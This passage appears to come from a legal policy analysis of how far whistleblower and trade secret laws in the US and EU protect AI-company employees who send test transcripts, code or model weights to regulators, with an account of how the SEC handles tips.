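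Saavedra allegedly took far fewer documents than Quinlan, yet she faced a criminal trial. This is partly because the records concerned children and their families, while her lawsuit focused on her own pay and working conditions. Some of the records may still have been relevant, since she had also accused the board of breaking rules on the assessment of children. Saavedra also allegedly took originals, which made the theft charge easier to support, while Quinlan had apparently left the originals with her employer.

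Patterson also pointed out that Saavedra could have asked a court to order the board to preserve evidence even before she sued. During the lawsuit, she could have demanded relevant records, and a judge could have removed the children's names or restricted who saw the files. This is a good argument against taking documents for a private lawsuit, but it is weaker when an employee only wants to warn a regulator, since she may have no lawsuit in which to demand records. She has to rely on the regulator's powers to obtain them, and on the records still existing when it asks.

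Albin dissented again, this time in the employee's favor. He would have dismissed the indictment, mainly because the prosecutor had cut off a grand juror's question about what Saavedra did with the documents. He also thought the factors in *Quinlan*, and the similar ones Patterson listed for the criminal trial, were too vague to tell employees in advance what was lawful. He warned that under those tests someone might win millions in a discrimination case and go to prison for taking the evidence. Patterson replied only that the meaning of *Quinlan* in discrimination cases was not before the court, which left employees with no clearer guidance.

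### The evaluator's extracts and transcripts

Suppose the fictional AI evaluator works in the United States, under a statute that forbids her company from punishing her for reporting to the regulator but does not address documents, so a judge borrows the *Niswander* factors. She might have sent either her written account with summaries and short extracts (package 2) or the full transcripts and test code (package 3).

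If she uses these records in her daily work, how she obtained them would favor her in both cases. It would favor her less if she went looking for evidence, as Niswander did. If she copied the whole results folder without checking what else was in it, the company could compare her to Cafasso.

Sending the documents to a regulator that protects confidential material should also count in the employee's favor, because such a regulator is much closer to a lawyer than to a colleague. *Cafasso* suggests that this would not excuse sending far more than her report needed.

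The two packages differ most in their content. The extracts bear directly on her allegation that the company left a failed test out of its risk report, and she can choose passages that show the failure without the weapon instructions. Full transcripts might contain those instructions and many answers unrelated to the failure. The test code could reveal trade secrets. Her employer would have a strong interest in keeping the full transcripts and the code confidential.

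Her reason for sending the extracts is that the company might deny that the test happened. That reason would not justify sending the code, but she might have another, such as a reasonable belief that the regulator could not otherwise rule out a faulty test. Her position would be much stronger if the regulator had asked for the transcripts, because *Niswander* gives weight to whether an employee was answering a formal request. An informal request from an investigator would probably carry less weight than a legal demand.

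A clear confidentiality policy would count against both packages. The remaining factor, whether she had another way to preserve the evidence, could decide the case. McKeague would probably say that she should have sent only the run number, the date and the names of witnesses, and that even the extracts went too far. Gilman's view could allow the extracts, particularly if she had good reason to fear that the company would delete the file. Neither judge's reasoning supports package 3 much, because package 2 would have established the omission.

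A judge who followed Gilman would therefore probably protect the extracts and might well refuse to protect the transcripts and code. If the judge also followed *Quinlan*, the company could still argue that it fired her for copying the records rather than for reporting what they showed, and a jury would have to decide whether to believe it.

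## How far do trade secret immunities protect a whistleblower?

An employee who hands over documents may face a trade secret lawsuit as well as dismissal. Judges in the discrimination cases weighed many facts, but Congress wrote a more definite rule for trade secrets in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. The Act's immunity, in 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b), has no express limit on how much a person may disclose.

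### What section 1833(b) requires

The recipient must be an attorney or a federal, state or local government official. Before 2016, the law exempted only reports to a government body with authority over the suspected violation. Congress dropped that condition, so an employee who writes to the wrong agency can still be immune. She may also disclose the information to the official "indirectly", for example through her lawyer. The immunity does not cover disclosures to foreign officials, so an American evaluator who sent trade secrets to a regulator in Brussels could not rely on it.

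The disclosure must be made in confidence, which rules out posting the material online. The section does not specify how an employee can meet this requirement, but she would be safer using an agency's secure channel and marking the material confidential.

The whistleblower must also make the disclosure "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". A suspicion is enough, so she keeps her immunity even if the company turns out to have obeyed the law. "Solely" is harder to satisfy, and companies have used it to argue that an employee had other motives.

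A separate provision covers trade secrets in court documents filed under seal, which the public cannot read. Contractors and consultants have the same immunity as employees, which matters in AI because developers sometimes hire outsiders to test their models.

Berkeley law professor Peter Menell explains the reasoning in *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). Lawyers and officials have legal duties to keep secrets, so a company should suffer little commercial harm when they receive its documents. Earlier law was less certain, and some courts had required whistleblowers to show that they handed over only "relevant" information. In Menell's account, that requirement discouraged people from coming forward. Congress therefore chose to restrict who may receive the material instead of making employees justify each document they disclose.

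### How courts have applied it

Timothy Loftus was a director of disability insurance benefits at the insurer Unum. In September 2016, company lawyers interviewed him for an internal investigation into how Unum handled claims. Over the next eight days, he took boxes and bags of documents from the office. He gave documents to his lawyer, and Unum sued him after he refused to return them.

In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), Judge Timothy Hillman of the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts refused to dismiss Unum's case against Loftus. At that early stage, a judge has to accept as true the facts alleged in the complaint. Unum's complaint did not show which documents Loftus had taken, whether his lawyer had all of them, or what else Loftus might do with them. Loftus had not filed a lawsuit of his own, and Hillman found it unclear what violation Loftus suspected.

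Menell objected that Hillman had treated an immunity as an ordinary defense. An immunity is supposed to end a case before the employee has to pay for lengthy litigation, but under Hillman's approach a company could force that litigation merely by questioning the employee's motives. Menell proposed that once an employee swears he gave the documents only to a lawyer or official for a permitted purpose, the company should have to produce concrete evidence that he did not. His proposal fits the aim of the law, but section 1833(b) contains no such procedure. A company that does not know what an employee took would also struggle to find that evidence.

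Seyfarth Shaw's *Defend Trade Secrets Act First Claim Tossed Based on Whistleblower Immunity* (2018) describes *Christian v. Lannett*, in which the immunity protected an employee. Wendy Christian had sued her former employer for discrimination. Her lawyers produced more than 22,000 pages of company documents in discovery, and the company countersued. In March 2018, a federal judge in Pennsylvania held that the immunity covered her disclosure of the documents to her lawyers.

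The ruling does not strongly support large disclosures, despite the number of pages involved. Christian had given the documents to her lawyers under a court's discovery order, and the company offered no facts suggesting that she or the lawyers meant to show the secrets to anyone but the company. The judge also did not have to apply the new law to her earlier conduct, including an alleged disclosure to her husband in 2013. Another judge later wrote that the case had "limited application, at best".

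That judge was J. Philip Calabrese of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio. The case, *FirstEnergy Corp. et al v. Pircio* (2021), is a better guide for someone who reports to a regulator. Michael Pircio worked for Clearsulting, a consulting firm that tested computer controls at FirstEnergy, an energy company. In July 2020, prosecutors charged the speaker of the Ohio House in a scandal involving a former FirstEnergy subsidiary. Pircio downloaded 57 FirstEnergy files. According to the two companies, Clearsulting had already fired him by then. He gave the files to a lawyer, who passed them to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets.

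Calabrese dismissed the trade secret claims. The companies had argued that further investigation might show that Pircio did not act "solely" to report wrongdoing. Calabrese called this speculation and thought that even impure motives would not matter when nobody alleged that Pircio had shared the files more widely than the law allows. On this reading, an employee who resents her boss can still be immune if she gives the files only to her lawyer and the government.

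Pircio succeeded where Loftus failed partly because his lawyer had written to Clearsulting that only the lawyer and government officials had received the documents. The companies attached this letter to their own complaint, so Calabrese could see where the files had gone. A similar letter could help other employees, though it is of little use to someone who wants to stay anonymous.

The amount of material did not decide any of these cases, but it could still matter, because a company can cite irrelevant files as a sign that the employee had another purpose. For example, a judge may question why an engineer reporting fraud included the designs for an unreleased product. But the engineer does not have to prove that every page was necessary, as she might under a strict necessity test. All three rulings come from trial courts, so other judges are free to disagree with them.

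### Dangers that break no law

Section 1833(b) requires a suspected violation of law, so it does not cover trade secrets about a danger that is legal, as LawAI notes. California's general whistleblower statute left the same gap, which SB 53 partly closes. The fictional evaluator could be immune if she reported that her company illegally left a failed test out of its risk report, but not if she reported only that it was about to lawfully release a dangerous model.

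An employee who wants to warn of a danger that breaks no law has an incentive to look for a legal violation to attach to her report. She might suspect, for example, that the company misled its investors about the model's safety. She can show trade secrets to a lawyer to investigate that suspicion, but only if that is her real reason for showing them. The regulator could then receive a complaint about securities law even though its staff most need to know about the model.

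### Obtaining and using the files

The immunity applies to "the disclosure of a trade secret" and does not mention acquiring one. The statute also leaves people liable for other illegal acts, "such as the unlawful access of material by unauthorized means". FirstEnergy and Clearsulting argued that Pircio was liable for obtaining the files because some had nothing to do with his work and some dated from before he joined the firm.

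Calabrese rejected this argument too. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, acquiring a secret is wrongful only if someone uses "improper means", which the Act defines to include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and electronic espionage. The definition does not mention exceeding one's permission to use a computer system. Calabrese added that it could be nonsensical to make a whistleblower immune for giving documents to the government but liable for getting them. Luxembourg's highest court had reasoned similarly in Antoine Deltour's case.

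Another judge could disagree, because the word "includes" suggests that the list is not complete. The companies also did not accuse Pircio of theft in their complaint, but a company with better advice might. An employee who steals a colleague's password or breaks through a security control would have a much weaker case than Pircio.

The immunity also does not cover using the secrets for other purposes. Calabrese discussed a 2020 Utah case, *Sorensen v. Polukoff*, that involved suspected health care fraud. The court protected the disclosure of documents to a lawyer and the Department of Justice, but not the alleged use of the same material to attract patients and encourage malpractice suits.

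### Claims under other laws

The immunity blocks claims under "any Federal or State trade secret law". A company can try to avoid the immunity by suing over the same documents for breach of contract, computer crime or conversion (wrongfully taking control of someone else's property).

This worked against Loftus. Hillman found that Unum was likely to win its conversion claim, so he ordered Loftus to hand over the documents without deciding whether the trade secret claims would succeed. Loftus had to deliver everything to the court by the next day. He and his lawyer also had to destroy their copies and could not give the documents to anyone else without the court's permission. Hillman was concerned that the documents might contain customers' health information. He thought the order did Loftus little harm because Loftus could ask for the documents in discovery if he sued.

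The last point is weak when an employee wants to warn the government rather than sue. Menell noted that the order presumably stopped Loftus from giving the documents to officials, which section 1833(b) is meant to allow. Menell also thought the conversion claim should have failed with the trade secret claims, because without them it would have had no basis for being in federal court. Hillman answered that a federal court may choose to keep such a claim. Even if it does not, the company may be able to sue again in state court.

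Pircio faced that risk even though he won. Calabrese held that the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act did not cover what Pircio had allegedly done. He also dismissed the contract claim as far as it related to that act or to the Defend Trade Secrets Act. He dismissed the remaining state-law claims too, but allowed the companies to bring them again.

Congress required employers to mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements, or to refer there to a policy on reporting violations. An employer that gave no notice can still sue the employee, and loses only the right to collect exemplary damages (extra money meant to punish) and legal fees from her.

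Securities law goes further by forbidding agreements that stop people from reporting violations to the SEC. The agency has brought 34 enforcement actions over restrictive agreements, according to Arnold & Porter's *Whistleblowing and the Media* (2025). LawAI says OpenAI employees relied on this rule when they complained to the SEC about the company's agreements. The rule helps an AI employee only if she has a securities violation to report.

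### Going to the press

A journalist is neither an attorney nor a government official, so section 1833(b) does not protect someone who gives trade secrets to a newspaper. Joshua Callington's case suggests American whistleblower laws may not help him against a contract claim either. He audited working conditions for UL, a company that checks suppliers for its customers. Arnold & Porter recount that he contacted a *New York Times* journalist in September 2023 and the newspaper named him as a source in an article about auditors' failure to detect migrant child labor. UL then found that he had moved more than 76,000 documents to his own storage and given the newspaper an unknown number of them. It fired him and sued for breach of contract, misappropriation of trade secrets and other wrongs.

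Callington asked the court to strike the complaint under an Oregon law against lawsuits meant to silence public speech. On 7 August 2025, Andrea Wood, a federal judge in Illinois, agreed that his statements concerned a matter of public interest, but held that laws protecting reports to the government did not create a public policy that would excuse him for giving confidential information to the press.

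The ruling settled only whether Callington could end the case early on that ground. Wood's reasoning would apply to one confidential page as much as to the 76,000 documents. Arnold & Porter, which advises employers, summarises the ruling as a finding that whistleblowing to the media "is not protected conduct", which is broader than what Wood had to decide.

Treating disclosures to the press differently is reasonable in AI cases. LawAI warns that legal protection for public disclosures about dangerous capabilities could help criminals or foreign governments reproduce those capabilities. But section 1833(b) has no exception for an employee who goes public after her regulator ignores her, while the EU's whistleblower directive protects some public disclosures in that situation.

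### The European exception

Article 5(b) of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive (2016/943) requires courts to reject a company's trade secret claim if the defendant acquired, used or disclosed the secret to reveal "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" and acted to protect the general public interest.

This exception is wider than the American immunity in several ways. It covers acquiring and using a trade secret as well as disclosing it, and it does not restrict who may receive the secret, so a source who went to a newspaper could rely on it. It also lists "misconduct" and "wrongdoing" alongside "illegal activity", and those words would be redundant if they covered only illegal acts. A company that knowingly released a dangerous model might therefore be guilty of misconduct even if the release was lawful, though a court would have to decide what the word covers.

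The exception in Article 5(b) is less predictable than the American immunity because a defendant must persuade a court that there was misconduct to reveal and that she was protecting the public, whereas in the United States she can point to the person who received her documents. Article 5(b) sets no limit on quantity, but recital 20 ties the exception to revealing "directly relevant" misconduct, which gives a company grounds to object to unrelated material. Like section 1833(b), the exception concerns trade secret claims and does not by itself defeat a prosecution for hacking. Someone whose report falls under the whistleblower directive can instead use the reasonable-belief test in Article 21(7) of that directive.

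### Model weights sent to a regulator

If the evaluator sent her regulator the weights of the model that failed the test, the size and value of the file would not take away her immunity from a trade secret claim in the United States. She would meet every condition in section 1833(b) if she sent it in confidence and solely to report that the company had illegally hidden the result. The company would probably argue that she must have had another purpose, because nobody needs a whole model to prove that a report left out a test. Under Calabrese's reading, that argument would fail unless the company could allege that she had shared or used the weights in some other way. She could still be liable for getting around access controls to copy the weights, and the company could sue her for conversion or breach of contract.

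In the EU, a court applying Article 5(b) would ask what the weights helped the evaluator reveal. They would add little to a report about a missing test result, but would matter more if she was warning that the model itself was dangerous and the regulator could confirm this only by running it. Her defense against a trade secret claim would therefore be stronger in the United States than in Europe if she was reporting the illegal omission, but stronger in Europe if she was reporting a dangerous release that no law forbade.

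## What do AI whistleblower laws say about confidential technical material?

The federal trade secret immunity does not cover warnings about dangers that break no law. California and Illinois have passed AI laws that protect some employees who give such warnings, and members of Congress have proposed similar protection nationwide. None of these American measures limits how much material a whistleblower may disclose, but all of them limit who may receive it. In Europe, reports about AI fall under the whistleblower directive and its necessity test.

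### Comparing the texts

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copies much of SB 53's wording. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

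Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025 with five colleagues from both parties, and the Senate referred it to a committee. Supporters were still suggesting amendments in July 2026. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* is a discussion draft by U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, dated 2 June 2026. It has no bill number yet, and its whistleblower protections are in section 113.

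| | California SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, Article 87 | S. 1792 (bill) | Section 113 (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees of frontier developers whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Same as California | People who learn of a breach through their work | Current and former employees and contractors | Same as S. 1792 |
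| Which dangers count | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's rules for developers | Same danger, or a violation of the Illinois act | Breaches of the AI Act | Violations of federal law involving AI, failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, and security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI | Violations of federal law involving AI, and disclosures of the kinds that federal civil service law protects |
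| Who may receive the report | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem | Same as California, plus the state emergency management agency | The employer or an authority, and the public under narrower conditions | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a manager, or a colleague with power to act | Same as S. 1792 |
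| Are trade secrets mentioned? | Not in the whistleblower section | Not in the whistleblower section | Yes, in the directive | No | No |
| Is quantity limited? | No express limit | No express limit | Yes, by the necessity test | No express limit | No express limit |
| Are nondisclosure agreements overridden? | Yes. Developers may not make or enforce one that prevents a protected report | Same as California | Yes. Contracts cannot limit the directive's protections | Contracts cannot waive the bill's protections | Same as S. 1792 |

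The table omits New York because its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The state attorney general's 2026 call for tips therefore gave AI workers a place to report but no new protection. Mondaq lists the laws she could use against a company, including the RAISE Act, a state data security law and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Someone who uses her portal must rely on general whistleblower law for protection, and on the federal immunity if the report contains trade secrets.

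### The right employee and the right office

SB 53 covers only employees whose work involves the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a catastrophe or a loss of control that injures someone. The version that LawAI analysed before the bill passed also included contractors and unpaid advisers. The fictional evaluator would probably qualify under the final law, since she tests whether a model will help build weapons. A colleague in sales who came across her transcripts would not, although California's general statute would still protect him for reporting a violation of law.

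A "catastrophic risk" must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also come from a model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. The enacted list leaves out a model that gives terrorists very effective help with conventional explosives, an omission LawAI objected to in a similar list in the earlier version.

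A careful employee could still send her report to the wrong office. Developers submit their summaries of risk from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, so the evaluator might write to the same office to correct a misleading summary. But SB 53 does not list that office among the recipients for employees' reports. She would be safer writing to the attorney general, who can pass her report on. If she wrote to the emergency office anyway, she might have to rely on the general statute, which does not cover dangers that are legal. Illinois avoided this problem by including its emergency management agency in its own list of recipients.

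California's SB 53, as enacted, and Illinois's SB 315 both require large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting process with monthly updates for the employee, though Davis Wright Tremaine says Illinois goes further than California on this point. California's law is stronger in that it lets employees sue and recover their legal fees. SB 315 creates no right to sue, so an employee in Illinois would probably have to use the state's older Whistleblower Act. SB 315 amends that act to cover good-faith reports of violations of the new law, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

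### How much could she send under the state laws?

Both state laws protect an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that "the information discloses" a danger or a violation. A company could argue that this wording protects the employee only for disclosing files that show the problem, not for any unrelated files included with them. The employee could reply that a court should judge the report as a whole. SB 53 is too new for anyone to be confident which reading is right.

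Even on the company's reading, the wording would require only that the material be relevant, which is an easier test to pass than necessity. Suppose the evaluator has ten transcripts that all show the model giving the same dangerous help. The tenth would pass a relevance test because it discloses the danger as clearly as the first, but it might fail a necessity test because the regulator could have learned the same thing from one or two.

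The company could also say that it fired her for copying the files rather than for reporting. SB 53 makes that defense difficult. Once she shows that her report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. It might be able to prove this if she had copied the model weights and it had fired everyone else who did so. That would be harder to prove if she had sent extracts from files she used every day.

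SB 53 does not mention lawsuits over trade secrets. It bars developers from enforcing a contract that prevents a protected report, which should defeat a claim under a nondisclosure agreement. But a trade secret claim doesn't depend on a contract, and the federal immunity applies only if the employee suspects a violation of law. The evaluator could have a right to keep her job after warning the attorney general about a lawful but dangerous release, but still face a lawsuit over the trade secrets in her warning. She could argue that the lawsuit is retaliation, but SB 53 does not settle whether it is.

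### What officials may do with the material

California regulates how officials handle a whistleblower's report more closely than what the report contains. Employee reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services may send them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. From 2027 the attorney general must also publish an annual summary of employee reports, without names or trade secrets.

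These rules depend heavily on officials' judgment. An official could strongly consider the risks and still forward a transcript containing weapon instructions to several other offices. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to restrict access to reports about internal use to staff who need to know, but sets no such rule for the attorney general, the main state recipient of employee reports.

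Illinois may have left a larger gap by mistake. Its law exempts from public records requests "any covered employee report made under Section 30", but Section 30 doesn't deal with employee reports, and the whistleblower protections are in Section 20. A court might treat the number as an obvious error, and other exemptions might protect trade secrets anyway. Until someone corrects the number, an employee in Illinois cannot be sure that her report will stay confidential.

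The same law has much more detailed rules for the outside auditors whom large developers must hire from 2028. Auditors may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work. To protect trade secrets and public safety, the developer may require them to read the materials on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions would be hard to apply to a whistleblower, because the company would have to know who she was and what she wanted to show the regulator.

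### Europe applies the necessity test to AI

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. An employee can report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, through the office's own whistleblower channel. Ganz and Koch, who advised on the channel, describe it in *AI Whistleblowing Law* (2026) as the first in the world to specialise in AI.

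Because of the necessity test, an employee who reports to the AI Office has to choose what she sends more carefully than one who writes to California's attorney general, but she also gets protection from trade secret claims that neither American state law offers. The directive covers only breaches of law, but these could include releasing a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks.

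### S. 1792 does not mention trade secrets

In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, a LawAI article, Bullock and Arnold (2025) approve of how S. 1792 balances whistleblowing against trade secrets. They note that the bill protects reports of danger only if they go to government officials or people inside the company. They do not expect it to protect disclosures to the media or watchdog groups.

The U.S. Senate bill forbids employers to punish someone for "any lawful act" in providing information to listed recipients, which include oversight bodies but not the public. The bill never mentions trade secrets and gives no immunity from lawsuits. Because it protects only lawful acts, other laws decide whether a whistleblower may include a trade secret in what she gives those recipients.

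The word "lawful" weakens the bill's protection in the cases where it is most needed. Suppose the evaluator warns a federal agency that her company is about to release a dangerous model, and her warning includes trade secrets. No law forbids the release. Without the federal immunity, the company could argue that her disclosure was unlawful and that the bill therefore does not protect her job.

She could argue that Congress is unlikely to have meant to protect warnings about lawful dangers but not the evidence for them. She could also point out that the bill counts failing to respond appropriately to a serious danger as an "AI violation". But the bill uses that definition only to decide which reports to protect, and does not make the failure illegal. A written account that revealed no trade secrets would avoid the problem, though the company might claim that even the test results were secret.

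The bill's requirement that the company failed "to appropriately respond" to the danger could also push employees to disclose more. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that a whistleblower would have to establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the response, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic. An employee who expects that defense has a reason to send internal emails and records of safety fixes as well as the test results. Removing the phrase, as they recommend, would let her make a smaller report.

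### What the House draft changes

Section 113 uses most of the same language as S. 1792, including "any lawful act", but defines an AI violation only as a violation of federal law, which leaves out security lapses and failures to respond to dangers. This is a little surprising, since Obernolte also introduced the House version of S. 1792 with Ted Lieu, a Democrat.

The draft may still cover lawful dangers, because it also protects the kinds of disclosures covered by the whistleblower law for federal employees, including reports of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". If a court applied that law to employees of private companies, section 113 could protect a warning about a dangerous model without proof that the company had responded badly. But Congress wrote that law for civil servants, and the draft does not explain how it would work at an AI company, so an employee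 who relied on it would be taking a considerable risk.

Section 121 of the draft would stop states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. California could still enforce its general whistleblower statute, because the draft exempts laws that apply to everyone, but it might not be able to enforce the whistleblower section of SB 53. An employee could argue that this section regulates employment rather than AI development, but if the rest of SB 53 became unenforceable, she would have fewer violations to report. The ban on state laws would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it, while section 113 has no expiry date.

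### Should the law limit recipients or quantities?

The main advantage of limiting recipients, as the federal immunity does, is that an employee can check a list before she sends anything. The limit also keeps secrets from rival companies, because they are never on the list.

But such a limit can produce odd results. Under S. 1792, an employee who sent one harmless page to a watchdog group would have no protection, even though an employee who sent a whole folder of transcripts to a member of Congress might be fully protected. If the researchers OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 did share information with an outside safety organization, the bill would probably not have helped them, however little they shared.

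The lists also include many more recipients than the single secure office that LawAI suggests. S. 1792 and section 113 allow reports to any regulatory or law enforcement agency and to any member of Congress, and neither requires the recipient to have secure systems or staff who understand AI. Ganz and Koch recommend that agencies receiving AI reports have technical expertise and systems that keep the information confidential. Without those, limiting who may receive reports protects a company's secrets much less, and also the public if the files contain hazardous detail.

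Limiting how much an employee may disclose reduces the harm from a leak, wherever the material goes. It also makes her less certain about what she may disclose, and the regulator may lose evidence if she leaves out a file that turns out to matter. The regulator can make up for this only if it knows the missing records exist and has the power to demand them.

A third approach is to protect any reasonable disclosure, including some to the public. The guide by Ganz and Koch recommends against protecting public disclosure in American law because there is no precedent for it. The amendments by Gitau and colleagues, who include Ganz and Koch, would add that protection to S. 1792, although they also call it unprecedented. Ganz and Koch work with the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a think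 tank. The two organizations published both documents in July 2026.

The amendments would protect someone who went public after official channels had failed, or who reasonably believed either that the danger was imminent and serious or that reporting would be futile or lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence. These conditions resemble those in the EU directive, but the proposal has no necessity test. It does not protect the disclosure of classified information, but it makes no similar exception for trade secrets or hazardous detail. An employee who met the conditions could therefore argue that the law protected her for publishing a full transcript, including weapon instructions, even when a summary would have warned the public just as well. Her claim might still fail because the bill requires a "lawful act" and the federal immunity does not cover publication.

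Neither document proposes a limit on quantity for reports to the government. Ganz and Koch would go further than S. 1792 by giving whistleblowers immunity from civil and criminal liability for protected disclosures, whatever their motives. That immunity would close the gap for trade secrets about lawful dangers, but the amendments to S. 1792 do not include it. The amendments would forbid employers to use confidentiality agreements to discourage reports, and would extend protection to outside evaluators who test a company's models under a written agreement. These evaluators may hold the same transcripts as the company's own staff, but S. 1792 might not protect them because they work for someone else.

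The case for limiting recipients rather than quantity is strongest when the recipient is a secure office with competent staff. A few unnecessary transcripts do little extra harm there, and a dispute over each one could discourage a useful report. Limits on quantity matter most when the material goes public, because nobody can take it back. Model weights are a difficult exception, since a leak from even a secure office could be irreversible. A legislature could write a specific rule for weights, for example by requiring employees to tell the regulator where they are instead of copying them. Employees would find such a rule easier to follow than a general necessity test, but none of the American texts contains a rule of this kind.

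## What makes a tip useful to a regulator?

A tip has to give officials a reason to investigate. They can prove the violation later, often with records they demand from the company. A regulator may therefore need much less information from a whistleblower to open a case than it will eventually need to prove the violation.

The SEC provides some of the best public evidence of what officials find useful. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, it pays whistleblowers whose information leads to successful cases, and it publishes orders that often explain how useful their help was. Its cases concern investors' money, so they are only a rough guide to what a safety regulator would need.

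### From submission to investigation

Suppose the fictional evaluator learns that her company told investors its newest model had passed every safety test. That could be securities fraud, so she decides to report it to the SEC, which accepts tips through its online portal or on a mailed or faxed form. According to the SEC's *Information About Submitting a Whistleblower Tip* (2024), she must state that she is filing under the whistleblower program if she wants the program's extra confidentiality or a chance of an award. She can stay anonymous, but then needs a lawyer to be eligible for an award.

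The SEC's *Enforcement Manual* (2026), which guides staff but does not bind the Commission, describes how staff assess each tip for apparent reliability, detail and possible violations of securities law. They usually forward tips that appear "credible, probative, and substantive" to a regional office or specialist unit. Probative information helps prove or disprove something that matters to the case. If a team is already investigating the company, the tip generally goes to that team. According to a National Law Review account written before the current manual, at least two SEC attorneys evaluate every tip.

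The staff who receive the tip may then open a "matter under inquiry", a preliminary stage for gathering facts. The manual describes the threshold as low and tells staff not to let incomplete information discourage them. They consider how serious the suspected violation is, how much investors could lose, whether the conduct is continuing and whether another agency would be better placed to investigate. A senior official must approve the decision.

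SEC staff should normally close the matter or turn it into a full investigation within 60 days. By then they need more than the tip, because they have to judge whether the facts suggest fraud or other serious misconduct and whether the case deserves their time. Once the SEC issues a formal order of investigation, they can subpoena documents or testimony.

The date of the failed test and the name of the results file could help staff judge whether the evaluator's allegation was worth pursuing and later write a narrow subpoena. Without those details, staff might have to request records of every safety test the company had run and search thousands of files for the right one.

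### Specific, timely and credible

The SEC wants information that is "specific, timely and credible". Under its rules, a whistleblower can qualify for an award if her information was specific, credible and timely enough to make staff open an investigation or look into new conduct, and a successful case followed from it. If staff were already investigating that conduct, her information generally has to contribute significantly to the success of the case.

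A specific tip gives staff something to check. If the evaluator wrote only that her company lied about safety, staff would hardly know where to begin. If she gave the date of the statement to investors and the run number of the failed test, they would have two records to compare. Her tip would be more credible if she said she ran the test herself. A short extract from the results could help too, since staff who can confirm one part of her account have more reason to trust the rest.

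A tip is more useful when it arrives early, which is a reason not to spend months building a complete file. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) explains that as time passes, evidence becomes harder to obtain and the deadline for bringing a case may pass. The agency reduced eight awards that year because the whistleblower had waited unreasonably long. Outten & Golden's *SEC Whistleblower Awards in 2026* (2026), a review by a law firm with a whistleblower practice, describes a reduced award of about $3.5 million in July 2026 to someone who had waited at least 27 months. For about a year of that time, the person had a lawyer and knew about the program.

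The number of tips is another reason to be specific. The SEC received about 27,000 whistleblower tips in the fiscal year ending September 2025. Two people sent about 12,000 of those, and more than 14,000 of the roughly 25,000 tips the year before. Tips from everyone else rose from about 11,000 to about 15,000. Phillips & Cohen's *SEC Announces 2025 Enforcement Results* puts the SEC's total number of tips, complaints and referrals from all sources at 53,753. Staff with that many submissions to sort could easily miss an allegation on page 300 of an attachment.

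### Original information and privileged material

To earn an award, a whistleblower must provide original information. This means that she knows it or worked it out herself, and that the SEC does not already have it from someone else. She cannot simply repeat allegations from a news article or a lawsuit, unless she was their source.

Analysis of public sources can count as original information. Zuckerman Law's *SEC Whistleblower Program* quotes the SEC's test, which requires the analysis to draw on several sources, including some that an ordinary person could not easily find without special knowledge, unusual effort or substantial cost. Together, the sources must strongly suggest a violation that the SEC could not reasonably have inferred from any one of them. An outside researcher who found that an AI company's technical papers contradicted its statements to investors might therefore qualify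 without taking anything from the company.

Privileged material, such as confidential legal advice, can hurt a tip. Under its rules, the SEC generally does not count information from privileged communications as original information unless the rules governing lawyers' conduct or other law would allow its disclosure. An email in which the company's lawyer discusses the failed test might therefore not count toward an award, even if it seems to be the evaluator's best evidence.

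The email could also complicate the investigation. The privilege belongs to the company, and an employee usually has no authority to give it up. If investigators read the email, the company could ask a court to exclude it or to remove them from the case. Debevoise's *New SEC Enforcement Cookbook Serves Up A More Transparent Wells Process* (2026) notes that the new manual tells staff not to assume a company loses its privilege when it hands over a document by mistake. The company's objection would be even stronger if an employee had sent the document without permission. The evaluator would do better to leave out the email and report the failed test, because telling a lawyer about a fact does not make it privileged.

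The SEC also normally excludes information from certain people whose jobs involve finding violations, such as compliance officers and internal auditors. Outten & Golden report that the agency made an exception in June 2026 for a chief compliance officer who had reasonably believed that going to the SEC was necessary to prevent substantial financial harm to investors. This condition resembles the necessity test in the EU directive, but it applies to the decision to report and does not limit how much the officer could send.

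### What the SEC has paid for

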